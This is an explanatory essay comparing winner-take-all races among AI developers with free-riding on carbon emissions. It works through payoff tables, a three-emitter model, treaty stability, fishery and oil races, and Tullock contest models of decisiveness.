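# Winner-take-all prizes in the AI race and free-riding on emissions: how the incentives differ

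## What do a polluter and an AI developer each gain by pressing ahead?

In both climate change and the development of advanced AI, each party can do best for itself by pressing ahead, even though all of them would be better off if everyone held back. Economists have two standard models of this problem. In a commons model, each party keeps the gain from its own activity while the harm is spread over everyone. Greenhouse gas emissions are the textbook case. In a contest, each party's effort raises its own chance of winning a prize and lowers everyone else's, as when several firms pursue the same patent. All or nearly all of a winner-take-all prize goes to one party, usually the first to finish.

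Writers on AI policy compare AI development both to a race for a winner-take-all prize and to free-riding on emissions, sometimes in the same paragraph. They are mainly discussing the companies and governments trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), defines AGI as AI able to take over the thinking that people now do in most or all work of economic or military importance.

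### A tonne of coal and a month of testing

When a government lets its power stations burn one more tonne of coal, the country gets the electricity and avoids the cost of cleaner power. The carbon dioxide mixes into the whole atmosphere and warms every country. If this country suffers a twentieth of the world's climate damage, it keeps all of the benefit of the tonne and bears a twentieth of the harm. The rest is an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision.

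Burning a tonne of coal looks better to a country whether or not others cut their emissions, and the coal is worth about as much to it either way. If the others cut, the country enjoys the milder climate even if it keeps burning, which economists call free-riding. If the others keep burning, giving up its own tonne will not protect it from climate change.

A company with a nearly finished AI model can spend another month on safety testing or skip it. Part of what it gains by skipping resembles a polluter's gain from burning coal, since it saves a month of salaries and computing and starts sales a month sooner. Part of the harm is also similar, because it falls on people who never bought the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, illustrates this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen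 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians and other motorists as well as the driver who bought the car. A manufacturer that answers only to its customers will spend too little on protecting everyone else.

Customers may also be a weak check on AI developers. Askell and colleagues describe how a market should punish carelessness through lost reputation, lower prices, lawsuits and regulation, but note that buyers can seldom judge how safe AI systems are. A company that skips safety work therefore keeps the savings and carries only part of the risk. If the risk is a catastrophe that would hit everyone, economists can treat it as a shared hazard created by one developer's speed.

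So far the company's incentives match a polluter's. But skipping the month may also change who arrives first, and the decision about the coal has no similar effect. Askell and colleagues list what arriving first can bring: patents or secrets that keep a company's product ahead, customers who find it costly to switch, and early access to hardware, data and research talent when those are scarce. How much the company gains from this depends heavily on how far ahead or behind its rivals are.

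What an AI company gains by skipping tests can depend on when its rival releases. In an invented example, a company will release its product on 1 March if it does a last month of testing and on 1 February if it does not. If its only rival released last autumn, or will release next autumn, skipping the tests does not change the order. If the rival plans to release on 15 February, skipping the tests puts the company first. But the rival can work this out too, drop its own month of testing and release on 15 January. The rival is then about two weeks ahead, as it was at the beginning, and neither product has had its last month of tests. Both companies gain a month of earlier sales, but their order has not changed. The electricity from extra coal does not cancel out in this way. If every country burns another tonne, each gets another tonne's worth of electricity, along with the damage.

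### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists often reduce situations like these to two parties with two choices each. The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. The table ranks each party's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with your rank first in each cell and the other party's second.

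| | The other holds back | The other presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You press ahead | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Pressing ahead gives you 4 rather than 3 if the other party holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other party also presses ahead. You therefore do better by pressing ahead in either case. The other party reasons the same way, so both end with 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back.

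That bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Abraham and colleagues describe two countries, such as the United States and China, that would each lose out by changing strategy alone but would both benefit by changing together. The cell with 3 for each is not an equilibrium, since either party can do better by changing its choice, and a promise to stay there means little unless somebody can enforce it.

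A small change in the ranking produces a different game. If mutual restraint is worth 4 to each party and pressing ahead alone is worth only 3, each party does best to hold back when the other holds back, and still does best to press ahead when the other presses ahead. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual pressing ahead, and the first is better for both parties. To hold back, parties in a trust dilemma need assurance about each other, while parties in a prisoner's dilemma need a change in their payoffs.

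The temptation to free-ride usually grows with the number of parties. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recounts the economist Mancur Olson's classic explanation that each member's share of a collective benefit shrinks as the group grows, so the personal cost of contributing is more likely to exceed it. By that reasoning, a handful of leading AI developers should free-ride less than nearly two hundred countries do on emissions. The inference is loose, because most of the harm from a careless developer would fall on people who don't develop AI. Still, if a few companies rush as hard as many countries pollute, free-riding may be only part of the reason they rush.

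### Who has compared AI with climate change

In March 2023 thousands of researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, written that year, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that goodwill would not deliver such a pause. He compared the problem to a city subway, where everyone benefits if everyone pays, but each rider does better by not paying, so long as most of the others do. He called climate change "a particularly close parallel", because neither greenhouse gases nor the dangers of AI stay inside the country that produces them. He wrote that China and Japan could carry on with AI research if the United States regulated its own, just as the United States and India could go on emitting under the voluntary Paris Agreement while the European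 Union and China cut. He concluded that rules need to be enforced.

Juvshik gives two reasons why a company would ignore a pause. First, it would share in the benefits of the safer AI that more careful companies produce. This is free-riding, like dodging a subway fare. Second, carrying on would let it "get ahead in the AI arms race". The subway comparison doesn't explain this reason, because dodging a fare doesn't put a passenger ahead of the others. Juvshik does not say which reason matters more.

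*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a report by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, analyses free-riding more carefully. One party's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. A stable climate is a public good, and the safe development of advanced AI may also qualify, according to the report. A company that pays for safety work bears the whole cost but gets only some of the benefit, so companies and states may each wait for somebody else to pay. The idea of a public good is an odd fit for a winner-take-all prize, because one party's having the prize leaves the others without it, and the point of winning is to exclude them.

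LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, model researchers' decisions to follow voluntary ethics guidelines as a commons problem. Each member of a group can follow a norm at a cost, and if too few do, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have. In their simulations, cooperation does best when groups are small, the cost is low and members think the risk of failure is high. For a given number of followers, a member who flouts the norm receives what a follower receives plus the cost saved, with no reward for finishing ahead of others. These findings therefore apply to developers who want to save money but may not apply to those who want to win. In a footnote, LaCroix and Mohseni doubt that conclusions from models of climate change and similar dilemmas apply fully to AI.

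*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), the broadest survey, treats AI as a family of collective-action problems. In some, private and common interests largely agree, as when companies settle on shared technical platforms. In others they diverge, as in a hostile race. The kind of problem also depends on whether people can exclude others from the good at stake, whether using it depletes it, and whether the outcome depends on one actor or many. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the paper, races are not always dangerous and might even bring useful AI sooner. They become dangerous when the wish to be quick conflicts with the common interest in safety.

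*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explicitly distinguishes race dynamics, in which competition directly undermines safety, from collective-action problems such as free-riding on others' safety spending. The distinction is hard to maintain, though. The paper's example of a free-riding country is one that welcomes limits on others while wanting to keep its own "development advantages", which is at least partly a racer's motive. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, avoids choosing between the two by giving each laboratory both incentives. Each competes for a commercial prize and bears only a share of the hazard.

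The blog essay *Is AI safety the new climate change?* compares the two public debates rather than the incentives. Both debates have points of no return and "doomers".

### The case that the two differ

The most direct argument against the parallel is *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an unsigned blog post of 24 July 2025. The post argues that overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas and become trust dilemmas as the damage mounts, so mutual restraint eventually becomes the best outcome for each party. The reward for overfishing shrinks as the sea empties. Countries also deal with one another repeatedly, can punish one another, and can all see the damage.

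The author argues that AGI has none of these correctives. Using an AI capability does not deplete it, and a leader may extend its lead. On the most pessimistic view, there is only one round, and the first developer to reach AGI wins permanently. Rivals cannot easily see how safe each other's work is. The dilemma is therefore permanent. Nuclear weapons share most of these features, yet states still reached partial agreements on them. The author attributes this to stabilisers that AGI lacks, chiefly a credible power to retaliate and tests that outsiders can detect.

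The climate half of this argument is open to challenge. Worse damage makes collective restraint more valuable, but it does not by itself let a country protect itself by cutting emissions alone. Cooperation has to depend mostly on repeated interaction and the punishment of free-riders, and Juvshik complains that nobody punishes them under the Paris Agreement.

The payoff tables in the post are also more alike than its title suggests. The two players' ranks are the same in the short-run climate game and the AGI game, and match the table above. Only the rank for "humanity" when both players cooperate differs, at 3 for climate and 4 for AGI. Ranks cannot show why an outcome is best, or by how much. A country's 4 is cheap energy in a world where others have cut back. A developer's 4, as the post describes it, might be the end of strategic competition, or most of the value that automation creates.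 Distinguishing a polluter from a racer therefore requires knowing how large the gain is and what it depends on.

A country gains about as much from each further tonne it emits as from the last, and its rank among emitters hardly matters. A developer's gain may come mostly as a single prize for being first. If so, a developer has a reason to hurry that a polluter lacks, and it would remain even if the developer had to pay for every harm it caused. If latecomers earn nearly as much as the winner, there is no such prize, and a developer gains from skipping a month of testing in much the same way that a polluter gains from burning another tonne of coal.

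### A prize, and belief in a prize

There is plenty of evidence that developers and governments believe in a winner-take-all prize, but whether one exists is a separate question that needs different evidence. The think tank Chatham House describes the key goal of US-China competition as the promise of AGI or "superintelligence" that would give the victor a strategic advantage its rivals could not match. Abraham and colleagues report that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI team towards 60-hour weeks as necessary to win the AGI race. Their model is based on the perceived benefits of moving first and the perceived risks of hurrying, and in it the country that comes second still gains from adopting the technology.

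It is much harder to establish that a winner-take-all prize exists in AI. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI might not have a first-mover advantage. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for the regulations to settle, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of going first. AI development could also be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a close rival is still a reason to hurry but nobody ever wins a final prize.

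The prize might also be real but not worth racing for. *Why AGI is not like climate change* presents this as the strongest objection to its own argument. A developer benefits from winning only if it can control what it has built, and haste makes losing control more likely. If the danger is great enough, the payoff for racing while the other developer holds back is closer to 1 than to 4, and the game starts to become a trust dilemma.

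Developers' belief in the prize is enough to explain their conduct. According to the post, the claims about the prize "don't have to be true to drive the game". But whether they are true affects how developers would respond to evidence. Good evidence could persuade them to slow down if the prize is an illusion, but would make them hurry more if it is real and within reach.

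## Why do emitters free-ride, and do they ever compete for a prize?

A government can have reason to keep its coal plants running even if it doesn't believe there is a prize to win. A simple calculation with three emitters shows why.

Each emitter could be a country or a bloc of countries. One that releases e units of carbon dioxide gets a benefit of 10e − e²/2 from the electricity, steel and transport that come with them. Every unit, whoever releases it, does damage of 2 to each of the three. If E is the total that all three release, an emitter's payoff is

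10e − e²/2 − 2E.

### Three emitters

An emitter's marginal benefit at e units is 10 − e, so each additional unit is worth less than the last. At 5 units, the next is worth about 5 to the emitter and does it 2 in damage, so it emits more. It stops at 8 units, where the marginal benefit has fallen to 2, equal to the damage. All three emitters reason this way, so total emissions are 24. Each gets a benefit of 48 and suffers damage of 48, for a payoff of 0.

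But each unit of emissions does 6 of damage in total, because it harms all three emitters. If they chose together, they would stop at 4 units each, where the benefit of another unit equals that damage. Total emissions would halve to 12. Each emitter would give up 16 of benefit and avoid 24 of damage, for a net gain of 8.

Now one emitter cuts to 4 on its own.

| | Emissions | Total | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
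| Each acts alone | 8 each | 24 | 0 each |
| All cut together | 4 each | 12 | 8 each |
| One cuts alone | 4 for the cutter, 8 for each of the others | 20 | −8 for the cutter, 8 for each of the others |

The emitter that cuts loses 16 of benefit and avoids only 8 of damage. The other two each avoid 8 of damage and give up nothing. Combined payoffs still rise from 0 to 8. The cut also achieves a third of the reduction that all three would have made together (4 units out of 12), and the others cannot cancel it by emitting as before.

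When one emitter cuts its emissions, the others keep releasing 8 units each. An emitter's next unit brings in 10 − e, where e is the amount it already releases, and costs it 2, however much anyone else releases. Releasing 8 is therefore the others' best choice whether the first emitter releases 8, 4 or nothing, and they have no reason to guess its plans or to hurry. They would have a reason if the largest emitter also won something that the others could not share.

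### When the others do react

Climate damage probably grows faster than emissions do, because a third degree of warming is likely to hurt more than the second. Economists call such damage convex. In the example, let each emitter's damage be E²/24 instead of 2E, so that another unit costs it E/12. At a total of 24 that is again 2, and all three start at 8 as before. When one of them cuts to 4, the next unit does less harm than it used to, and the other two each raise their emissions to about 8.3. The total falls to about 20.6 instead of 20. Their reaction undoes a seventh of the cut. (If damage jumped at a known threshold, restraint by one emitter might decide whether everybody was spared, and the others could react quite differently.)

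Industry can also move abroad. If the cutter's steelworks close, some of their customers will order from the other two countries, which then gain more from emitting. Suppose each one's benefit rises to 10.5e − e²/2. Each then emits 8.5, the total is 21, and higher emissions abroad offset a quarter of the cut, which economists call carbon leakage. The cutter's payoff is −10 instead of −8, while each of the others gets about 11 instead of 8.

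Leakage brings in some rivalry, because the orders one country loses go to another. But countries compete for shares of many markets, and one with higher carbon costs loses some business at the margin and keeps the rest. At least in Europe, the fear of leakage has had more effect than leakage itself. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) looked for leakage from European manufacturing after the European Union put a price on carbon and found no evidence of it. That price was low for years, and the EU gave heavy industry many of its permits free, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of a high price.

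### Why deep climate treaties stay small

A treaty could curb free-riding, but no world government exists to enforce one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined which treaties would last without an enforcer. Such a treaty is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

The same arithmetic, with five emitters instead of three, shows how this test affects a treaty. The benefits are unchanged, and each unit emitted still does damage of 2 to each emitter. Treaty members choose the emissions that maximize their combined payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Members of a two-member treaty therefore count damage of 4 per unit, members of a three-member treaty count 6, and so on.

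| Members | Emissions of each member | Total | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | – | −32 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | −30 | −24 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | −24 | −8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | −14 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Each of the five emitters would get 0 if all of them joined the treaty, and −32 if there were no treaty. But a member that left the five-party treaty would get 16 as the only outsider. A member of a four-party treaty would also gain by leaving, since it would get −8 instead of −14. In a three-party treaty, a member gets −24 whether it stays or leaves. The treaty therefore settles at two or three members, and even three members cut only 12 of the 40 units of emissions.

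When a member leaves, the rest cut less, because they stop counting the harm their emissions do to the leaver. As the treaty grows, the leaver's loss from this grows more slowly than its gain from leaving. A bigger treaty asks each member for a deeper cut, so a leaver gains more by going back to emitting 8 units. Adding more emitters of the same kind does not help. With a hundred of them, the stable treaty would still have no more than three members, and they would cut 12 units out of 800.

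Barrett's own first model is richer than this because it works out the number of members, the terms of the treaty and the response of outsiders together. In it, a treaty can attract many members, but mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating. In his second model, countries deal with each other indefinitely, so they can punish cheats. But punishing by polluting hurts the punishers too. Once a country has cheated, the others may do better to forgive it and start again, and a country that foresees this has less to fear from cheating. Barrett allowed only punishments that the injured countries would want to carry out. He concluded from both models that agreements can do little when many countries share the resource. Finus (2008) lists the paper among a handful from around 1990 that began a fast-growing literature on the stability of such treaties.

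The history of climate treaties fits the result reasonably well, since so far no climate treaty has been both demanding and nearly universal. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts with penalties, but only for developed countries, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each country choose its own target, and 195 of the 198 parties to the UN climate convention had signed it by mid-2023. The United States has since left it for the second time.

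### Is free-riding really the obstacle?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger rejected the free-riding diagnosis in a 2020 article, *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*. They argued that climate policy is mainly a fight within each country between groups that would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and groups that would gain. If free-riding were the problem, they reasoned, governments would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders, and would match their efforts to those of other countries. They reviewed what governments had done and found neither pattern.

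Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, also disputes that cutting emissions is a tragedy of the commons. A cut can bring local benefits such as cleaner air, countries care about the climate to different degrees, and early action makes later action cheaper. In the example, if each unit of emissions also did 1 of damage to the emitter through dirty air, the emitter would stop at 7 instead of 8 without any treaty. An essay on E-International Relations discusses another article, by Colgan and co-authors, that also starts by rejecting the collective-action framing.

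Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the two tests were irrelevant because standard models of collective action predict neither pattern. The example of the three emitters supports them. Without a treaty, each emits 8, compared with 10 if it ignored the climate, so each does something, but too little. They also don't match each other's cuts. When one emitter cuts, the others keep their emissions the same if damage is constant and emit more if it is convex. A government that passes some climate laws and ignores what its neighbours do is therefore behaving like a free-rider in the model.

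This reading of the model seems right to me, but it makes the free-riding theory hard to test, because one of the few things that could count against the theory is countries acting as if they did not free-ride. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that positive evidence for free-riding was still missing.

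If countries free-ride in the way the convex example describes, they should do less when others do more. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, tested this by comparing the number of climate laws that each of about 200 countries passed in a year with the number that all the others had passed the year before. The two rose together, even after allowing for each country's own trend. Indexes of the strictness of environmental policy, covering 40 to 50 mostly larger economies, gave the same result. When other countries' average strictness was a point higher, a country's own was between 0.8 and 1 point higher the following year.

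Two American elections provided a sharper test. Other governments could expect less climate action from the United States after Donald Trump's victory in 2016 and more after Joe Biden's in 2020, so free-riders should have done more after 2016 and less after 2020. Melnick found no clear change after 2016. After 2020, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12 percent. The 2020 comparison covers roughly four years on either side of the vote, including a pandemic and the run-up to the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, where governments were due to present new targets. Melnick reports that the result holds after adjusting for timing, and describes the broader correlations as probes rather than proof of cause.

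Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that invests heavily in clean energy signals that it expects the investment to pay, and others become more willing to try. In the formal model, governments still have an incentive to free-ride, but learning outweighs it when they are optimistic enough. Melnick also distinguishes doing less because others do more from doing less than would be best for everyone, which people tend to conflate in this debate. The evidence bears on the first, and countries could copy each other's laws for decades while all still doing far too little.

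Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, estimated how many tonnes of emissions cuts other countries pledged for each tonne the United States pledged. They compared the Paris targets with projections that the International Energy Agency published in November 2014, on the day the American and Chinese presidents announced their targets. Other countries pledged 3.9 tonnes for each American tonne by 2030, or between 2.5 and 3.0 under the targets as later updated, and between 7.0 and 10.8 tonnes by 2050.

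These figures are less impressive than they look. The rest of the world emits about seven times as much as the United States, so equal percentage cuts would give a ratio of about seven. The ratio also doesn't show how many of those tonnes other countries would have promised anyway. And pledges are easy to make, as Houser and colleagues acknowledge; they used pledges because actual emissions also depend on growth and technology, which would blur the comparison. *Climate targets sputter in most countries* (Schonhardt, June 2025) reported that none of the roughly 40 countries followed by Climate Action Tracker had strengthened its 2030 target in its latest plan.

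Some evidence suggests that politicians care what other countries do. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries. Worry about free-riders would explain that vote, but senators from coal states might have had other reasons for it.

The two theories are easier to reconcile than their proponents suggest. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, published by the British Academy, describes how fossil-fuel producers pass the costs of climate policy on to consumers or lobby to prevent it, and still calls the outcome a global collective-action problem. In the example, domestic politics decides the benefit formula. A government close to the coal industry might treat its benefit as 11e − e²/2 and emit 9 units. Its successor, elected by people who want clean air, might use 9e − e²/2 and emit 7.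 An observer would see emissions change with elections and not respond to other countries, as Aklin and Mildenberger say, because domestic politics explains most of the difference between the two governments. But both would emit 4 units more than they would if they counted the damage to the other two countries, so even the greener government free-rides.

### Races to capture a shared resource

Unlike the cases so far, some commons problems involve racing. When a regulator sets a total catch for a fishery and closes it once boats have landed that amount, each fish belongs to whoever catches it first. Say the limit is 100 tonnes and two boats can each land 5 tonnes a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat gets 50 tonnes. If one doubles its capacity, the season ends within a week, and that boat catches about 67 tonnes while the other catches 33. If the other then does the same, they are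 back to 50 tonnes each in a five-day season, and both have paid for equipment that did not increase their catch.

This happened in the Alaskan halibut fishery, where by the early 1990s the season had shrunk to a few openings of about 24 hours. Crews went out in bad weather because they had no other day to fish. In 1995 regulators gave each boat owner a fixed share of the catch, so owners no longer had a reason to hurry, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

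Oil fields produced the same race. Oil flows underground towards wherever the pressure is lowest, and American law traditionally gave it to the landowner whose well brought it up, so a landowner who waited could lose it to the neighbours. In the East Texas field in 1931, owners drilled so fast that the price of a barrel fell from about a dollar to under 20 cents, and the governor sent in troops to shut the wells. Pumping too quickly also wastes the underground pressure, which leaves some of the oil in the ground for good.

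These are contests, since one boat's gain is another's loss, but they are not winner-take-all. A boat with twice its rival's capacity gets two thirds of the fish, and a slow well still produces something. Decisiveness, the degree to which a lead settles who gets the prize, is fairly low in both cases. The waste can still be severe, because it is worth hurrying for every extra tonne.

Emitting carbon dioxide is different because one country's emissions do not stop another country from emitting. If governments ever divided a fixed global budget according to past emissions, countries would have a reason to emit early and claim a larger share. There are already small signs of such manoeuvring. Most developing countries define their Paris targets as cuts below a "business as usual" forecast, which they can write themselves. Houser and colleagues found that several of these forecasts were well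 above independent ones, which makes a modest target look like a large cut. High forecasts affect who has to do the work of cutting emissions, but they don't reward any country for coming first.

### Competing for clean-technology industries

The closest thing to a prize in climate policy is the industry that will replace fossil fuels. Solar panels, batteries and electric cars get cheaper to make with scale and practice, and suppliers gather near the factories that buy from them, so an early lead can widen. Governments openly compete for this industry. The United States offered large tax credits for domestic clean manufacturing in 2022 and cut many clean-energy credits back in 2025. In 2024, the EU set a goal of being able to make 40% of the clean technology it needs each year by 2030.

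The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. In 2025, it found that China had built more than 70% of the world's electric cars in 2024.

This competition mostly pushes countries towards the common interest. A government that subsidises solar factories to beat its rivals makes panels cheaper for everyone, and the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, according to the International Renewable Energy Agency. Competing for the prize therefore tends to reduce the harm from emissions. By contrast, an AI developer that skips tests to finish first might win the prize, but its haste also adds to the risk.

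The lead has not been permanent either. The German company Q-Cells was the world's largest maker of solar cells in 2008 and filed for insolvency in 2012, after newer Chinese competitors undercut its prices. Japan was the first country to sell lithium-ion batteries, in 1991, but Chinese companies now dominate that business too. Leading has also not always been profitable. LONGi, one of the largest Chinese solar manufacturers, lost more than 8 billion yuan in 2024 as the industry's capacity exceeded demand. Countries that lost the manufacturing race could still buy the panels, at prices too low for some of the winners to break even.

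The power to cut off other countries' supplies looks most like a winner-take-all prize. When China restricted exports of several rare-earth metals in April 2025, some carmakers elsewhere had to stop production because they lacked rare-earth magnets. But even this power weakens with use. Within months, the US Defense Department had bought a stake in an American rare-earth mining company to reduce the country's dependence on China.

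## How does a prize that only one can win change the incentives?

AI developers may face a harsher contest than countries competing for solar factories, because the developer that finishes first might take the whole prize. Adding such a prize to the three-emitter example shows how it would change the emitters' choices.

### The three emitters with a prize

Let e now stand for any activity that benefits the party doing it and harms all three, such as burning coal or hurrying an AI model to release. A party's benefit is 10e − e²/2, as before, and every unit still does damage of 2 to each party. One party will also receive a prize worth 90, and each party's chance of winning it equals its share of total activity. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying for government favours. A party's expected payoff is

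10e − e²/2 − 2E + 90 × e/E.

A party keeps adding activity until one more unit would gain it nothing. With the others' activity held fixed, that happens when

10 − e − 2 + 90 × (E − e)/E² = 0.

Without the last term, the solution is still 8. The last term is the amount that another unit adds to the party's expected prize. If all three parties choose the same e, then E = 3e and the term becomes 20/e, so the condition is 8 − e + 20/e = 0 and the solution is e = 10. At that level, another unit of activity brings no ordinary benefit (10 − e is zero), but it adds 2 to the party's expected prize, which equals the damage that the unit does to that party. Each party now has a benefit of 50, damage of 60 and an expected prize of 30, for a payoff of 20.

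If the three chose together, they would still stop at 4, and each would get 38. Somebody wins the 90 however fast they go, so the prize gives the group no reason to hurry.

| | No prize | Prize of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity when each acts alone | 8 | 10 |
| Payoff when each acts alone | 0 | 20 |
| Payoff when all hold to 4 | 8 | 38 |
| Cost to one party of cutting to 4 alone | 8 | 21 |
| Gain to one party from breaking an agreement to hold to 4 | 8 | 26 |

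The loss from cutting alone, in the fourth row, assumes that the other two don't cut. The party that cuts loses 18 of ordinary benefit and avoids 12 of damage. Its chance of the prize also falls from a third to a sixth, which lowers its expected prize by 15. A polluter that cuts alone doesn't face this last loss. Each of the other two avoids 12 of damage and, because of the prize, also gains 7.5 in expected winnings.

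### Is it because the prize can't be divided?

The prize being indivisible does not by itself cause the rush. A risk-neutral party, meaning one that cares only about averages, values a one-third chance of 90 as much as a certain 30. If the three drew lots for the prize, with equal chances however active they had been, each would expect 30 more than before, the last term of the condition would vanish, and each would go back to 8.

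The parties would also rush if the prize were divided. If each received a guaranteed share of the 90, equal to its share of total activity, its payoff formula would be the same and it would again choose 10. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, describe these as two interpretations of the same Tullock contest, in which a party gets either a chance of winning the whole prize or a guaranteed share of it. A halibut boat that lands a larger share of a fixed catch has the same incentive as a company that spends more for a better chance of winning a single patent.

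| | Equal chances or shares for all | Chance or share depends on relative activity |
|---|---|---|
| One party gets all 90 | 8 | 10 |
| The parties divide the 90 | 8 | 10 |

What matters is that a party's reward depends on its position relative to the others. (People who dislike gambles do not value a one-third chance at a full third of the prize. According to Gan, attitudes to risk can then change effort in either direction, depending on liability.)

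Suppose that instead of a prize, an outsider paid each party 2 for every unit of activity, taking nothing from its rivals. Each party acting alone would again choose 10, but the best common level would rise from 4 to 6 because the payments would be a gain to the group. With a prize of fixed size, extra activity only changes who gets the prize.

### How decisive is a lead?

In the example so far, a party twice as active as its only rival wins two times in three. Other contests reward a lead more or less strongly, and economists represent this by raising each party's activity to a power r before working out its share of the total. At r = 0, activity makes no difference and both parties are equally likely to win. At r = 1, the contest is the one above, and at r = 3, the party with twice its rival's activity wins eight times in nine. The exponent measures how decisive a lead is, and Hirshleifer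 (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, calls it the "mass effect parameter".

With three parties and a prize of 90, the prize term becomes 20r/e, and each party's payoff works out at 30 − 10r.

| Decisiveness | Activity of each party | Payoff of each party |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 8 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 0 |
| All-pay contest | random, average 14.7 | −27 |

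In every row, the best common level is still 4, with a payoff of 38. At a decisiveness of 3, the three are no better off than they would be without the prize.

The last row shows the limit as r grows without bound. The most active party wins for certain, however small its lead, and the others get no prize for their activity. Economists call this an all-pay contest because it works like an auction in which losing bidders also pay. No fixed choice is stable. If all three chose 15, one could win outright with slightly more, and once the level rose far enough, a party would do better to drop back to 8 and give up on the prize. In the equilibrium where all three behave alike, each picks a level at random between 8 and about 21. Each would be better off without the prize. In the race-to-the-precipice model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams cut safety to be first to build a powerful AI,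 and the leading team likewise wins for certain, however small its lead.

In the example, parties would be active even without a prize. When the prize is the only reason for effort and every unit of effort costs the same, competition uses up the prize's value at a lower level of decisiveness. Under the formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), three contestants competing for a prize of 90 are each left with 30 − 20r, where r is decisiveness, so nothing is left once r reaches 1.5. With two contestants, the whole prize is used up when r reaches 2.

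The size of the prize also matters when each extra unit of effort is harder to add than the last. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that contestants then spend less than the prize is worth if it is small and can spend more than it is worth if it is large. The effect is milder in the example. At r = 1, a party that raises its effort from 8 to 10 bears an extra cost of 2, against an expected prize of 30. With a prize of 360, it raises its effort to 13.8, at an extra cost of about 17 against an expected prize of 120. The share of the expected prize lost to its own extra effort roughly doubles, from about 7% to 14%.

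Greater decisiveness doesn't always increase waste. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) analyses a contest in which effort peaks before the all-pay limit, because beyond some point contestants choose their effort at random and often hold back. The three parties follow a similar pattern. At a decisiveness of 5.8 they all choose about 15.5 and get −28 each, slightly worse than in the all-pay contest.

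### Ratios and differences

Tullock's formula depends on the ratio between contestants' efforts. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which only the difference counts, so each extra unit of lead multiplies a contestant's odds by the same factor. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sorted the reasons economists give for different contest formulas into four types and found that all four can lead to the family that includes the ratio form, which helps explain that form's popularity. But the choice of form affects who should welcome a pause.

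Three hypothetical AI developers are one, two and three months from release. In the difference-form contest, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 1.5. In the ratio-form contest, those odds are inversely proportional to the months the developer has remaining.

| Months to release | Chances, difference form | Chances, ratio form |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (on schedule) | 47%, 32%, 21% | 55%, 27%, 18% |
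| 7, 8 and 9 (all wait six months) | 47%, 32%, 21% | 38%, 33%, 29% |
| 2, 4 and 6 (all go at half speed) | 61%, 27%, 12% | 55%, 27%, 18% |

An equal delay does not change the gaps between the developers' release dates, so they stay in the same order under either formula. In the difference form, every developer's odds also stay the same, so none has a competitive reason to object. In the ratio form, the leader loses much of its advantage. Halving everyone's speed leaves the odds unchanged in the ratio form but helps the leader in the difference form, because it widens the gaps.

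The difference form seems more natural for release dates, because a customer who gets a product a month earlier doesn't much care whether it took one year or five to build. Gan uses it this way in a model of AI laboratories. It would fit less well if AI sped up AI research so much that a month's lead late in the race were worth more than a month's lead early on.

Restraint can also last more easily in the difference form than in the ratio form. In the ratio form, a party that makes no effort loses everything if its rival makes any. If both made none, either could go from an even chance to certain victory with a tiny effort, so peace is never an equilibrium, as Hirshleifer points out. In the difference form it can be, because a small effort gives only a small advantage. In his example, two sides compete for a prize of 100 with a sensitivity of 0.04, so each unit of lead multiplies the odds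 by about 1.04. Neither side gains by making any effort, and each has an expected gain of 50.

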